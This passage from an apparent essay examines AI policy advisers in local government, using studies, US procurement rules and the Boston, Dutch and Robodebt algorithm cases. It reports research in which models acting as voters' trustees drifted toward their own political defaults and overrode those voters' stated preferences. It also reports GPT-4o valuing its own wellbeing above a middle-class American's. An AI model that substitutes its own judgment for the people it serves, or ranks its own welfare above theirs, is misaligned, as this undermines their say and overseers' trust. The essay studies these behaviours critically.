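*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* replies that opacity makes a decision illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of obligations to the public. For instance, a driver might be unable to contest a fine because no official could explain it. This correction is reasonable, but most of the practical objection to opacity remains, because residents who can't see how the adviser reached its recommendation will struggle to find out whether anybody has violated their rights.

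Seth Lazar, who also co-wrote *Can LLMs advance democratic values?*, argues that anyone who governs owes people a justification of what their power is for, how it is used and who uses it. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar, 2022) defines power as the ability to shape other people's lives without their being able to do the same to you. A better estimate of wellbeing helps justify only what the power is for. Justifying how it is used requires public rules, consistent treatment and a way to contest decisions. Lazar holds that using power wisely isn't enough to justify who uses it, because the governed also have to authorise that person.

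Lazar argues that a reasonably competent citizen must be able to find out whether people in power are using it legitimately and with proper authority. He derives this publicity requirement from the example of a town that wants 100 special constables to deal with litter. A computer picks them at random and notifies them directly, and the town keeps no record. The next day a constable orders you to pick up some litter. Neither of you can establish that he has any authority, so Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give him any. The government owes the necessary explanations to the whole political community, not just to the people a decision affects. It doesn't have to explain every decision, so long as it could do so if citizens asked.

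The council would therefore owe an explanation to people on the other side of town as well as to the neighbours and the drivers. It would have to tell them who chose life satisfaction as the aim, what weights the adviser used and how to object, but it wouldn't have to teach them statistics. A citizen couldn't check even these things from the published account of the UAE's Cabinet adviser.

Neither Danaher nor Lazar gives the council a reason to prefer the poll to the wellbeing estimate simply because it is a poll. Any statistician can challenge a published equation. A language model's forecast of how residents would vote is much harder to inspect, although it sounds more democratic. If the council replaced the equation with the forecast to respect public opinion, it would make its decision harder to question without having asked any residents what they want.

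### Voters who know little

Most residents won't have read a study of noise and sleep, and some will vote on a rumour. The philosopher Jason Brennan thinks uninformed and irrational voters should not have a vote at all. Caplan reports in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* that Brennan has an answer to the expert/boss fallacy. Brennan can argue that incompetence disqualifies people from holding power over others, as it would disqualify a surgeon, without claiming that knowledge entitles experts to rule.

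This avoids the fallacy, but somebody still has to decide who is incompetent, and that choice will be as controversial as the choice of experts. Estlund raises the possibility that educated people share a bias that nobody has yet thought to check for. He doesn't claim that they do. His argument requires only that a reasonable person could suspect it, given how often privileged groups have mistaken their own outlook for good judgment.

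Groups may also know more than their average member. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) discusses Hélène Landemore's argument that many people who think differently can outperform individual experts by deliberating. Rost cautions that this argument assumes minds of broadly the same kind and may not hold against an AI far more capable than any person. In the night closure example, the residents have a simpler advantage because they know about the nurses and the adviser may not.

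Ignorance weakens the authority of people's preferences less than it weakens their value as evidence of wellbeing. If residents oppose the road closure because they wrongly believe it would double their journey times, their opposition is weak evidence that it would harm them. The obvious response is for the council to tell them the real journey times and ask again, which takes little effort and lets everyone keep their vote. Any remaining opposition has some other cause, such as the residents' view of what the road is for.

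### Minorities, children and future people

A majority can mistreat people as badly as an expert can. Caplan's *The Bossy Majority* (Cato Unbound, 2006) gives the example of a panel of economists that stops voters from imposing a tariff. Caplan thinks the panel is protecting consumers from the majority more than it is pushing the majority around. Estlund agreed in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that majorities boss people too. He has never denied that there can be legitimate bosses, but he does deny that knowing best is enough to make someone a legitimate boss.

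Christiano argues that democratic decisions have authority because they treat people publicly as equals, so they lose it when they violate the core of democratic or liberal rights. A court may then strike them down, if courts in that country reliably catch such violations and let other laws stand. This limit protects only democratic rights, liberal rights such as freedom of expression, and a minimum of economic resources. A few thousand people who sleep badly beside a road probably aren't suffering a violation of any of these, so the limit won't help them if 60% vote to keep the traffic.

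Measured wellbeing adds the most to a vote here. The poll counts each neighbour once, whereas the wellbeing estimate also reflects how much more a neighbour has at stake than a driver. If the same neighbours also lose on the airport, the bus depot and the waste site, they begin to resemble Estlund's permanently subjected people, even though they have votes. An adviser that recorded who loses each decision could warn the council about this pattern, which no single poll or wellbeing estimate would show.

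Children and people not yet born can't vote, so the argument from an equal say has little to offer them. Benjamin and colleagues found that voters care a great deal about their own children's health. That concern may not extend to other people's children, and it is likely to be weaker still for people living in 2080. Voters' preferences about the lives of children and future people aren't those people's own preferences, and may be poor evidence of their interests. Estimates of outcomes, such as asthma attacks among young children in Stockholm, should therefore count for more in these cases.

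Life satisfaction is an awkward measure of the interests of people who can't vote, however. A toddler can't rate her life from 0 to 10, and nobody can survey the unborn, so the adviser has to extrapolate from adults who are alive now. Their lack of a vote also doesn't give the adviser a right to decide for them. Someone has to, but an elected council has a better claim to do so than a model does, provided that somebody presents their interests to the council.

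### Whether advice needs legitimacy

A defender of AI advisers could accept all of this and still argue that it doesn't apply to advisers, because legitimacy concerns the right to decide and advisers don't decide. On this view, an adviser no more needs a mandate than a textbook does.

*On Having an Equal Say* gives the example of a trial, where an expert witness may have a decisive influence but the jurors make the verdict, because only they have the recognised power to do so. This holds only if the jurors have a substantive role and don't simply sign whatever the witness puts in front of them. A substantive role requires protections, powers and resources that guard them against improper influence.

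Existing institutions suggest what a substantive role involves. Rost notes that legislatures can delegate power to central banks and regulators because they can monitor these bodies, judge their performance and take the power back. He also discusses Joseph Raz's theory that an authority is legitimate when following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. On this view, people don't need to understand the authority's reasoning, but they need to be able to judge its record independently. A council could meet that standard by checking whether earlier closures had the effects the adviser predicted, but not if it learns about those effects only from the adviser.

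If officials routinely accept what the system recommends, that doesn't prove they have stopped thinking, because good advice deserves acceptance. Suppose an adviser makes 100 recommendations and 5 are bad. A careful council that catches 4 of the bad ones, and never rejects a good one, accepts 96. A council that approves everything unread accepts 100. The acceptance rates are close even though only the first council catches bad advice. An auditor could tell the two councils apart by inserting recommendations with deliberate errors, or by asking officials why they rejected the next-best option.

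An accurate adviser makes this problem worse. Danaher cites chess teams that pair a person with a computer. The best human players were not the best partners, because they were too inclined to second-guess the machine. Officials who learn the same lesson will defer more as the adviser improves, and they may be right to. But although the council keeps the final say, it gradually loses influence to the people who set the adviser's aims and weights.

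Those people are often experts whom nobody elected. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, consider two objections to letting experts decide what values an AI system should have. One is that it gives the experts illegitimate authority over others. The other, which they find more promising, is that it leads to illegitimate coercion. This second objection succeeds only if the system's values can coerce people, the coercion would be illegitimate, a democratic process could justify it, and a process run by experts couldn't prevent the wrong. When a driver is fined for using the road at night, it is the council that coerces the driver, not the adviser that recommended the closure. If councillors chose the closure after weighing the alternatives, they have to justify the fine. If they would have approved anything the adviser recommended,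 then whoever chose the adviser's weights did much to determine that the driver would be fined, and the driver can fairly ask who authorised that choice.

The more a council depends on an adviser, the more legitimacy the adviser needs. A search tool that gives officials twenty studies needs to be honest and reasonably complete. A system whose recommendations pass without discussion needs nearly everything people would require of a decision-maker, including aims that an elected body has approved, methods that outsiders can inspect and a way for residents to object. Most advisers probably fall somewhere in between. Even councillors who study every recommendation can't choose an option the adviser never listed, such as a lorry ban, so residents need a way to add options as well as contest those listed.

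## What language models do when asked to judge people's interests

A council can ask a language model how a resident would vote on the night closure, which makes the model a delegate, or which outcome would leave her better off, which makes it a trustee in Burke's sense. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tested four models in both roles. When the models acted as trustees, their votes moved towards the policies they themselves favoured.

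### One hundred invented voters

All the voters in the experiment were fictional. The researchers had GPT-4o invent 100 Americans (39 Democrats, 36 Republicans and 25 independents) and write a biography of each. One biography describes Carlos Ramirez, a 29-year-old manager at a technology firm who lives with his brother in San Diego, votes Democrat and plays in a local soccer league.

The models voted on ten contested policies, including a higher minimum wage, stricter abortion rules and more immigration. They also voted on five policies on which experts largely agree: limiting carbon emissions, allowing genetically modified food, keeping tariffs low, putting fluoride in water and requiring vaccination for school. Each policy came in two versions with opposite meanings, which could reveal whether a model tended to vote yes regardless of content.

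GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku first gave their own yes-or-no answers on whether each policy would benefit society, which Fulay and colleagues call the model's default. As a delegate, the model then read a person's biography and predicted that person's vote. As a trustee, it scored from 0 to 100 how well off the person would be if the policy passed and if it failed, and a formula turned the scores into a vote.

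### Two formulas for weighing the future

The researchers used two formulas. For the first, the model scored each of six five-year periods, and the total for a "yes" vote was

U(yes) = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅.

Here u₀ is the score for the first five years, u₅ is the score for the last five, and α is a number between 0 and 1. The "no" vote has its own total, and the trustee votes yes if the "yes" total is larger. A higher α gives later periods more weight. All six periods count equally when α is 1, but the last counts only 1/32 as much as the first when α is 0.5.

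For the second formula, the model gave just one short-term and one long-term score:

U(yes) = α × short-term score + (1 − α) × long-term score.

In this formula a high α favours the short term, so the same letter has the opposite effect.

Suppose a model expects the night closure to annoy a driver at first but improve her sleep later. It gives "yes" 40 in the short term and 80 in the long term, and gives "no" 60 and 50. The second formula then produces these totals:

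U(yes) = 40α + 80(1 − α) = 80 − 40α

U(no) = 60α + 50(1 − α) = 50 + 10α

They are equal, at 56 each, when α is 0.6. Below 0.6 the trustee votes for the closure, and above 0.6 it votes against.

In a similar example for the first formula, "yes" scores 40 for the first five years and 80 for each later period, while "no" scores 60 for the first five years and 50 for each later period. The trustee then votes for the closure whenever α is above about 0.4. At α = 0.8, the trustee votes for the closure under this formula and against it under the other. Anyone comparing advisers that use such a weight would need to know which formula each one uses. The researchers' charts average the two methods along a single α axis, which makes sense only if they reversed one of the scales. All the trustee results below are weighted mostly toward the long term.

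### A shift towards the model's own view

On contested policies, every model agreed with its own default more often as a trustee than as a delegate.

| Model | Agreement with its default as a delegate | Agreement as a trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

By default, all four models answered in favour of more immigration. They predicted that 59% of the voters would support it when acting as delegates, but voted for it on behalf of 92% when acting as trustees. On some policies, the trustee results showed no disagreement. GPT-4o predicted that about a third of the voters would oppose universal healthcare, then judged that all 100 would be better off with it. A council that received only the trustee result could not tell that the policy was controversial.

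The defaults were mostly liberal, but Claude Sonnet opposed raising the minimum wage and considering race and gender in hiring. On both policies, its trustee votes moved away from its default, so the drift is a tendency with exceptions.

The same shift seems more desirable on policies where experts agree. Average support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75% among the delegates to nearly 100% among the trustees. Claude Sonnet's agreement with experts across the five policies rose by 17 percentage points, and Claude Haiku's by 4.

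GPT-4o mini's agreement with experts fell, and the paired wordings help to explain why. As a trustee, it always voted for a proposal to allow genetically modified food, but it also voted 97% of the time for a proposal to ban it. Claude Haiku did nearly the same. Fulay and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o mini wasn't capable enough to produce reliable scores. A council could easily run the same check by asking its adviser whether residents would benefit from closing the road at night and, separately, whether they would benefit from keeping it open. If the adviser answers yes to both, the council should ignore its scores.

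The models' defaults on carbon and vaccines already matched the expert position almost everywhere, so those results don't show that trustees defer to experts. The models may have moved towards their own view in both halves of the experiment, and in one half that view happened to be well supported. To tell whether trustees follow experts or their own defaults, researchers would need to test policies on which experts agree and the model's default is wrong. This matters for an unusual local scheme like the night closure, because the council can't know beforehand whether the adviser's default is sound.

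### Whose votes changed

The models' votes on behalf of Republicans changed most. On contested policies, these votes matched the models' own defaults only 19% of the time when the models acted as delegates, but nearly 62% of the time when they acted as trustees. The figure rose only slightly for independents, from 78% to 81%, and fell for Democrats, from 92% to 86%. On these numbers, Republicans account for slightly more than all of the average rise.

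Agreement also rose more for people with low incomes, from 54% to 76% for those earning under $50,000, compared with 73% to 78% for those earning over $100,000. On issues where experts agree, Republican voters' support for the expert position rose from 68% to 87%, and low earners' support rose from 79% to 88%. A government that switched from a delegate to a trustee would overrule some groups much more than others, with better results on some issues and possibly worse results on others.

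Margaret Anne Thompson, one of the invented voters, is a Republican in poor health who supports her daughter and grandchildren. GPT-4o predicted that she would vote against a government pension for everyone over 65 because she believes in self-reliance. Acting as her trustee, it scored the pension at 85 in the short term and 90 in the long term, compared with 50 and 40 without it. Her vote changed because the model counted her finances and health and left out her belief in self-reliance. Giving more weight to the future made no difference, since the pension scored higher in both periods and so wins at every value of α.

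Claude predicted that Maria, a Republican who lives with her elderly parents, would oppose universal healthcare. Acting as her trustee, it scored the policy 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term, and scored not having the policy 75 and 50. Her vote therefore depends on the weight chosen between the short and long term, and it changes at α = 0.5.

A state pension probably would help Margaret, who is ill and short of money, so the model may not have been imposing its politics in her case. Some of the shift towards the models' defaults could reflect the voters' real interests. That explanation is less convincing for the proposal that people should eat less meat for the sake of the environment. GPT-4o predicted that 31% of the 100 voters would vote against it, but judged that all of them would personally be better off if it passed.

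The instructions also limited trustees to considering benefit to the voter, which one instruction defined as "financial, social, personal, and professional". If someone opposes a universal pension because she thinks it unfair to taxpayers, her reason isn't about her own benefit, so it has no obvious place in the score. Of the causes of disagreement described earlier, this kind of trustee can correct misprediction, but it treats other aims and concern for others as if they were mistakes.

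### Invented voters and invented scores

Since the voters don't exist, nobody can check whether the delegates predicted their votes correctly or whether the trustees served their interests. GPT-4o also wrote the voters' biographies, which may be stereotyped. The delegates attributed opinions to independents that were much closer to Democrats' than to Republicans', which might reflect the biographies more than the views of real American independents.

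A more serious weakness of the welfare scores is that they came from GPT-4o. Margaret's 85 and 90, for example, weren't based on surveys of people before and after they received a pension. The trustee was therefore following a model's opinion of what is good for people, and the experiment can't show what would happen if it followed measured wellbeing. An adviser that took its estimates from published studies would have less room to drift towards its own view, though it could still do so when choosing which studies to trust.

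The models are also old. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Fulay and colleagues don't say which versions of Claude they used. Each company's larger model shifted more on contested policies than its smaller one, by 15 points versus 13 for Claude and 20 versus about 10 for GPT. Newer, more capable models might shift further, but two pairs of models are too few to establish a trend. The study covered only American policies.

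Acting as a delegate also has risks, which Fulay and colleagues compare to sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear even when it is bad for them. They accept that acting as a trustee may sometimes be desirable, but want the system to tell users when it does so. They also warn that widespread use of AI trustees could concentrate power in the companies that supply the models.

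### How models value different people

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured the values behind such defaults in more detail. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak and a 10% fall in global poverty, and required each model to pick one from each pair. They asked each question several times and in both orders, because the order of the options can affect the answer.

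From these choices they estimated an average value μ and a spread σ for every outcome, using the equation

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)).

The left side is the probability that the model picks x over y, and Φ converts the gap between their values into that probability. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap as large as the combined spread gives about 84%.

Sets of values fit models' choices better as the models became larger, whereas no set would fit random choices well. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triplets were circular in the way that Ana, Ben and Cara's preferences were. Larger models' values were also more similar to one another, so governments that bought advisers from several companies to get a range of judgments might get less variety than they expected.

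Consistent values can still be bad ones. To see how GPT-4o divided benefits between people, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of people, N, in each outcome and fitted a curve:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b.

The numbers a and b can differ for each group. The researchers found where two groups' curves reach the same height and used this to calculate how many lives in one country the model would exchange for a life in another. GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

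The shape of the curve matters even if every group has the same a and b. On a logarithmic curve, helping ten people instead of one adds as much value as helping 100 instead of ten. Helping 6,000 residents instead of 4,000 adds less than a fifth of that amount, whereas a sum of WELLBYs counts the extra 2,000 people in full. An adviser that relied on values like these would undervalue policies that help very large numbers of people, and its written recommendations might not show that it was doing so.

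These exchange rates come from GPT-4o's forced choices between short descriptions, not from a real budget task. When asked directly, the same model may answer that it doesn't prefer one country's people to another's. Its values could still affect its answers to open-ended questions. When researchers asked such questions, including which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option they valued most a little over 60% of the time. A council can limit the danger by setting each resident's weight itself and using ordinary software to add up the results.

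The researchers also offered GPT-4o a choice between $1,000 immediately and a different sum up to five years later. It discounted later sums hyperbolically, as people tend to, with much the same bias towards the present as the smoker's. If a council let the model choose α, this bias would affect that choice as well.

### A simulated citizens' assembly

Mazeika and colleagues then tried to replace a model's values with those of a citizens' assembly, a group of people chosen by lot to reflect the population. They had a language model play citizens with profiles drawn from US census data and recorded which outcomes these simulated citizens preferred. They trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, to give the same pattern of answers.

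Training raised the model's agreement with the assembly's majority from 73.2% to 90.6% of test questions. The model's political views also moved away from the cluster where the researchers had found most other models, although the training hadn't directly aimed at this. The experiment shows that developers can shift a model's values towards a chosen target with fairly simple training, and that the change carries over to new questions.

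It doesn't show that the target was the public's view. A language model simulated the citizens, so any errors it made about poor people or Republicans would have passed into the trained model. The simulated citizens also never met to hear evidence and change each other's minds, which is the main reason for holding an assembly. A council using this method could replace the simulated answers with those of real residents and keep the rest of the procedure.

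### Political leanings in 2026

In June 2026 The Washington Post tested whether popular chatbots gave balanced answers to controversial political questions. Wulfsohn (2026) reports in *Most prominent AI chatbots have liberal bias, new study finds* that ChatGPT's answers leaned left 80% of the time. According to Frazier and Reddie, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 were the only leading models that gave neutral answers at least half the time.

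The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 presented both sides in 57% of cases and only left-leaning arguments in the other 43%. xAI has promoted Grok as an "anti-woke" chatbot, and Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it still gave left-leaning ones more often. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab says it built on "conservative principles", made a left-leaning argument twelve times as often as a right-leaning one. The Decoder suggests that Grok learned from the same data as its rivals, or even from their answers.

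The problem also appears outside American politics. Danish researchers tested models from the ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families in February and March 2026. They found the chatbots biased and recommended against using them for political advice, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026).

A one-sided answer can be unbiased. If the evidence that vaccines are safe is overwhelming, a model that gave both sides equal space would mislead an official. But many political questions depend on values, and an official considering them needs to see the arguments that a one-sided answer would leave out.

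A model could also pass the Post's test and still give the council slanted scores. It might set out both sides perfectly when asked whether cities should restrict cars. But when it scores how the closure would affect each resident, it might give high marks for quiet and low marks for being free to drive. The council would receive a column of numbers with no political argument in it. Fulay and colleagues found their drift in this kind of scoring, so a test of an adviser's neutrality should include the scores as well as the answers to direct questions.

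### What US agencies must require

The US government requires the language models it buys to be politically neutral. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, sets out two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", they must be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

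Under the order, developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless these are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". An official who tells an AI adviser to rank options by life satisfaction, or to follow the polls, has prompted the judgment. The order appears to allow either aim, as long as the user chose it or can see it.

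The order deals less well with a lean that nobody intended. The models in Fulay's experiment may have picked up their defaults from training data without any developer choosing them. The order's specific ban covers only intentional judgments. Its general demand for neutrality could cover unintended ones, but the order doesn't say how an agency should measure neutrality. Truth-seeking can't settle the value of α either, because no fact determines how much a resident's next five years should count against the 25 after them.

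The White House budget office turned the order into purchasing rules in OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures, including a way for staff to report answers that break the principles. They must ask every vendor for four things:

- a policy on acceptable use
- a summary of how the model, system or data works, including known risks
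- guidance for users
- a way to send feedback

An agency that needs more assurance can also ask for the standing instructions that shape a model's answers and for bias test results. The rules don't apply to national security systems, and they expire in December 2027 unless the budget office extends them.

Agencies have applied the rules in different ways. The Energy Department set out its required steps in *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05*, dated 8 May 2026. In October, the Pentagon issued contract templates that its branches can adapt to the risk of each purchase, according to Harper's *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026).

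The General Services Administration, which buys technology for much of the government, softened the wording of its final AI contract clause. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on embedding partisan judgments. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factually. But the government can still run automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend a model at any time. Contractors have seven days to report a material change that makes a model's answers substantially more biased. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 and covers chatbots, agents and document tools that handle government data, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

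A neutrality rule can itself create bias if vendors try to please whoever is in power. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* warns that pressure on chatbots to lean conservative would undermine trust in them. But when Brookings gave political quizzes to seven chatbots, it found that only Grok had changed much in response to the political shift in Washington.

Frazier and Reddie point out that agencies still have no standard for how much skew should rule a model out. They propose scoring models against the reasoning of a representative public panel. Agencies could also make better use of their existing powers when they buy an AI policy adviser. The budget office's example of a bias test is a pair of prompts on a political topic. An agency could instead ask the vendor for a pair about two people who have the same income, health and family but belong to different parties.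 The model would score the same policy for each person, then predict how each would vote.

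## Evidence from algorithms used in government

None of the models in those experiments advised a real government, but simpler algorithms have affected real people for years. The case most similar to the night closure is an algorithm-designed school timetable that Boston adopted on 6 December 2017 and scrapped 16 days later. Its main aims were better sleep for teenagers, fairness and cheaper buses. More than 8,000 people signed a petition against it.

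### How the algorithm set start times

Boston's 125 public schools started at roughly 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30 so that one bus could serve up to three schools each morning. According to Boston.com's *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* (2017), 73% of secondary students started at or before 8:00, which the American Academy of Pediatrics considers too early for teenagers. A third of elementary students finished after 4:00, and some walked home in the dark.

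Moving one school's start time changes which buses are free for the others, so the district had struggled for decades to change anything without raising costs. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019), in *From School Buses to Start Times*, describe the algorithm they built at MIT to search for a whole new timetable at once. In simplified form, it gives each timetable a total cost:

total cost = η₁c₁ + η₂c₂ + η₃c₃ + …

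Each c measures how badly the timetable does on one aim, for example by counting the high school students who start before 8:00. Each η is the weight the district gives that aim, and the algorithm can't determine what that weight should be. The algorithm picks a few schools at random, finds the best times for them while keeping the other schools' times fixed, and repeats this until the weighted total stops falling.

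The district based its aims on public meetings and other consultation. It wanted later starts for high schools, earlier finishes for young children, priority for schools with many special-needs pupils and money moved from buses to classrooms, all without favouring some groups over others. Officials relied on research linking early starts to poor sleep, but they didn't estimate how much better off families would be. The district counted getting a child home before dark as a gain, but none of its aims covered the parent who had to leave work at 1:30 to collect that child.

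### What parents had told the district

Slides from Boston Public Schools' *Adjusting School Start Times* (2017) report a survey of 6,365 parents and 2,102 staff, who rated possible start times between 7:00 and 9:30 on a scale from 1 to 7. Times between 8:00 and 8:30 were the most popular, but people disagreed widely, even within a single school.

The researchers tried to build these preferences into the timetable. They rescaled each person's ratings so that the favourite time scored 1 and the least favourite 0, then averaged them, counting parents twice as much as staff. This corrected for people who rate everything high or low. It also removed most of the information about how strongly people felt, because the scores ran from 0 to 1 both for a parent whose ratings had ranged from 1 to 7 and for one whose ratings had ranged from 3 to 4.

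Raising the average score even slightly would have required dozens more buses and could have cost tens of millions of dollars. Every start time had supporters and critics at every school, so the district stopped trying to maximise the score and focused on its broader aims.

That was reasonable up to a point, but the survey had asked how people felt about particular start times, not about changing from one to another. Parents who disagree about the best time may still agree that a two-hour change is too much. Response rates were also lower at schools with more disadvantaged pupils, and Bertsimas and colleagues acknowledge that the survey couldn't show whether poorer families wanted different times for their younger children.

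### Who gained and who lost

The new timetable would have cut the share of high school students starting before 8:00 from 74% to 6%, and the share of elementary pupils finishing after 4:00 from 33% to 15%. It would also have spread the popular start times, between 8:00 and 9:00, more evenly across racial groups. The law professor Ellen Goodman reports in The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019) that only 39% of white students, and smaller shares of other groups, had those times under the old timetable. Under the new one, about 54% of each major racial group would have had them.

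But 84% of schools would have had to change their start times, some drastically. WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017) reports that 17 schools, mostly for younger children, would have opened at least two hours earlier. One elementary school would have finished at 1:55 instead of 4:10. Karp (2017), in *BPS Parent*, reports that the number of elementary schools starting at 7:15 would have risen from 6 to 29.

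Roy Karp's three-year-old daughter attended the Henderson, a school that teaches children with and without special needs together. She was fed through a tube overnight and took almost two hours to get ready for school. The district had promised exceptions for schools with many medically fragile children, yet it moved the Henderson's start time from 8:30 to 7:15.

The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, objected that parents of colour were more likely to have low-paid jobs with inflexible hours. After-school care for two children at one YMCA cost more than $700 a month, which was a third of the income of a family of four at the poverty line and would be 7% for a family earning $10,000 a month. The district's fairness analysis counted how many children in each group got each start time, so a 7:15 start counted as the same burden for both families. A measure of wellbeing that included parents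 might have shown the difference.

### Why the plan failed

Families learned their schools' new times the day after the vote. Protesters came to the next School Committee meeting with signs such as "Families over algorithms". On 22 December the superintendent, Tommy Chang, withdrew the plan, saying it "caused a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended" (GBH, 2017). Six months later he was no longer superintendent, according to Education Next's *Not So Apolitical, After All*.

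Bertsimas and colleagues attribute the delay to the amount of change and to protests by some families. They argue that an algorithm lets leaders decide by a standard the community has agreed on rather than by the "political whims of special interest groups". The MIT professor Joi Ito came to a similar view after first opposing the plan. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, Ito (2018) recalls the designers showing him a photograph in which nearly all the protesting parents were white, although only about 15% of families in the school system were white. He suspects that the families who gained followed the issue less closely, and thinks people would have considered the new timetable better overall if they had understood its aims.

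One photograph is weak evidence about who objected, though. The NAACP and Lawyers' Committee's *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools' Re-evaluation of Bell Times* supported later high school starts but welcomed the delay for elementary schools, and said that a fair plan requires more than an equal spread of start times. According to the campaign group Citizens for Public Schools (2018), the district never showed parents the actual changes during 18 months of consultation, and nobody asked high school students. When a youth programme surveyed three dozen of them, all opposed the plan. The sample is tiny, but finishing later could stop students from getting to jobs or collecting younger siblings, and sleep research doesn't measure either effect.

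Goodman thinks the people who lost out might have objected however well the district explained itself. But she faults it for not letting families try out the model or challenge their own result. The algorithm could also have limited disruption, since the designers' technical appendix lists "limiting change" among the aims it can include. If the penalty were the square of the number of hours a school's start time moves, moving two schools by an hour each would give a total penalty of 2, while moving one school by two hours would give 4. With enough weight on that penalty, the algorithm would avoid most of the two-hour shifts, though the buses would cost more or the good start times would be less evenly spread.

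The critics therefore have the better explanation. Some opposition was unavoidable, but a draft timetable would have shown the district, before it voted, what its aims left out. Many parents supported the change for teenagers, and their objections were largely about harms to wellbeing that nobody had counted, so Boston is not a clear case of people rejecting what was good for them. One Henderson parent predicted that things would work out after a year, but the plan never took effect, so nobody knows whether she was right.

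### San Francisco's second attempt

Two of the Boston designers, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin, tried again in San Francisco with Zhen Lian. A new state law required schools to start later, and pupils were learning from home in the 2020–21 school year, so the district could begin with what Delarue calls a clean slate.

This time the researchers used a rougher estimate of bus costs, which cut the time needed to produce a timetable from 30 minutes to tens of seconds, according to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue now teaches. Officials could tick constraints in a spreadsheet, see which timetables were possible, and choose among thousands that were good enough instead of receiving one "best" answer. In 2021 the district changed the times of all 133 schools and saved more than $5 million a year on buses.

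INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025) reports that a majority of nearly 28,000 elementary school families and staff surveyed approved of the changes to start times. The number who answered may be much smaller, because Patel's *Surprise?* (2023) analysed 6,304 responses from what appears to be the same survey, and 531 of those were blank. Average satisfaction was 3.26 on a scale from 1 to 5, slightly above neutral, and 2.98 among African American families. It averaged 4.09 among parents who got their first-choice time and 1.84 among those who got their third choice.

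San Francisco's timetable survived and Boston's did not, but the law and the pandemic may explain this as well as the software does. The spreadsheet also gave control to officials rather than parents. A tool like it would help a council see, for example, that a lorry ban costs little more than a night closure, but residents would still need a separate way to say which they preferred.

### When the aim was to recover money

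Two national scandals did far more harm than Boston's timetable. The Dutch tax authority paid parents a childcare allowance, and from 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud. Staff checked the applications with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that lacking Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score and that staff were not told why the model had flagged someone.

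The authority combined this with an all-or-nothing rule. A parent who couldn't account for a few hundred euros of a €10,000 allowance might have to repay all of it. Some parents waited years for an answer to their objections. Early official estimates were that about 26,000 parents had been harmed, and later counts were higher. A parliamentary inquiry's report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020), found that the authorities had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It blamed ministers, parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax authority, so the model was only part of the cause. The cabinet resigned in January 2021.

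Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used only simple arithmetic. It took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported while claiming benefits. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job, claimed benefits and correctly reported no income for the other half. Averaging would give A$1,000 a fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight she claimed. The government demanded repayment unless people could disprove such discrepancies, often with payslips several years old.

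In 2021 Australia's Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Some people had appealed to a tribunal and won, but the department went on calculating debts the same way for everyone else.

Both systems aimed to recover money, not to maximise wellbeing or follow public preference, so they aren't evidence against an adviser that does either. They show what can happen when the people affected can't, in practice, contest the aim or the result. Boston's parents could do so because the district published every school's new time at once, nine months before the change. They shared information and organised within days. Debt letters, by contrast, arrive one household at a time, and each recipient may think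 she made the mistake herself.

A vote on fraud checks would have been weak protection, because most voters don't claim the benefits in question.

### Claimants and everyone else

In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) asked 3,249 people in three samples about using AI that decides benefit claims faster than public servants but wrongly rejects more people. Roughly half the participants answered for themselves, and their answers show how many extra wrongful rejections they would accept in return for faster decisions.

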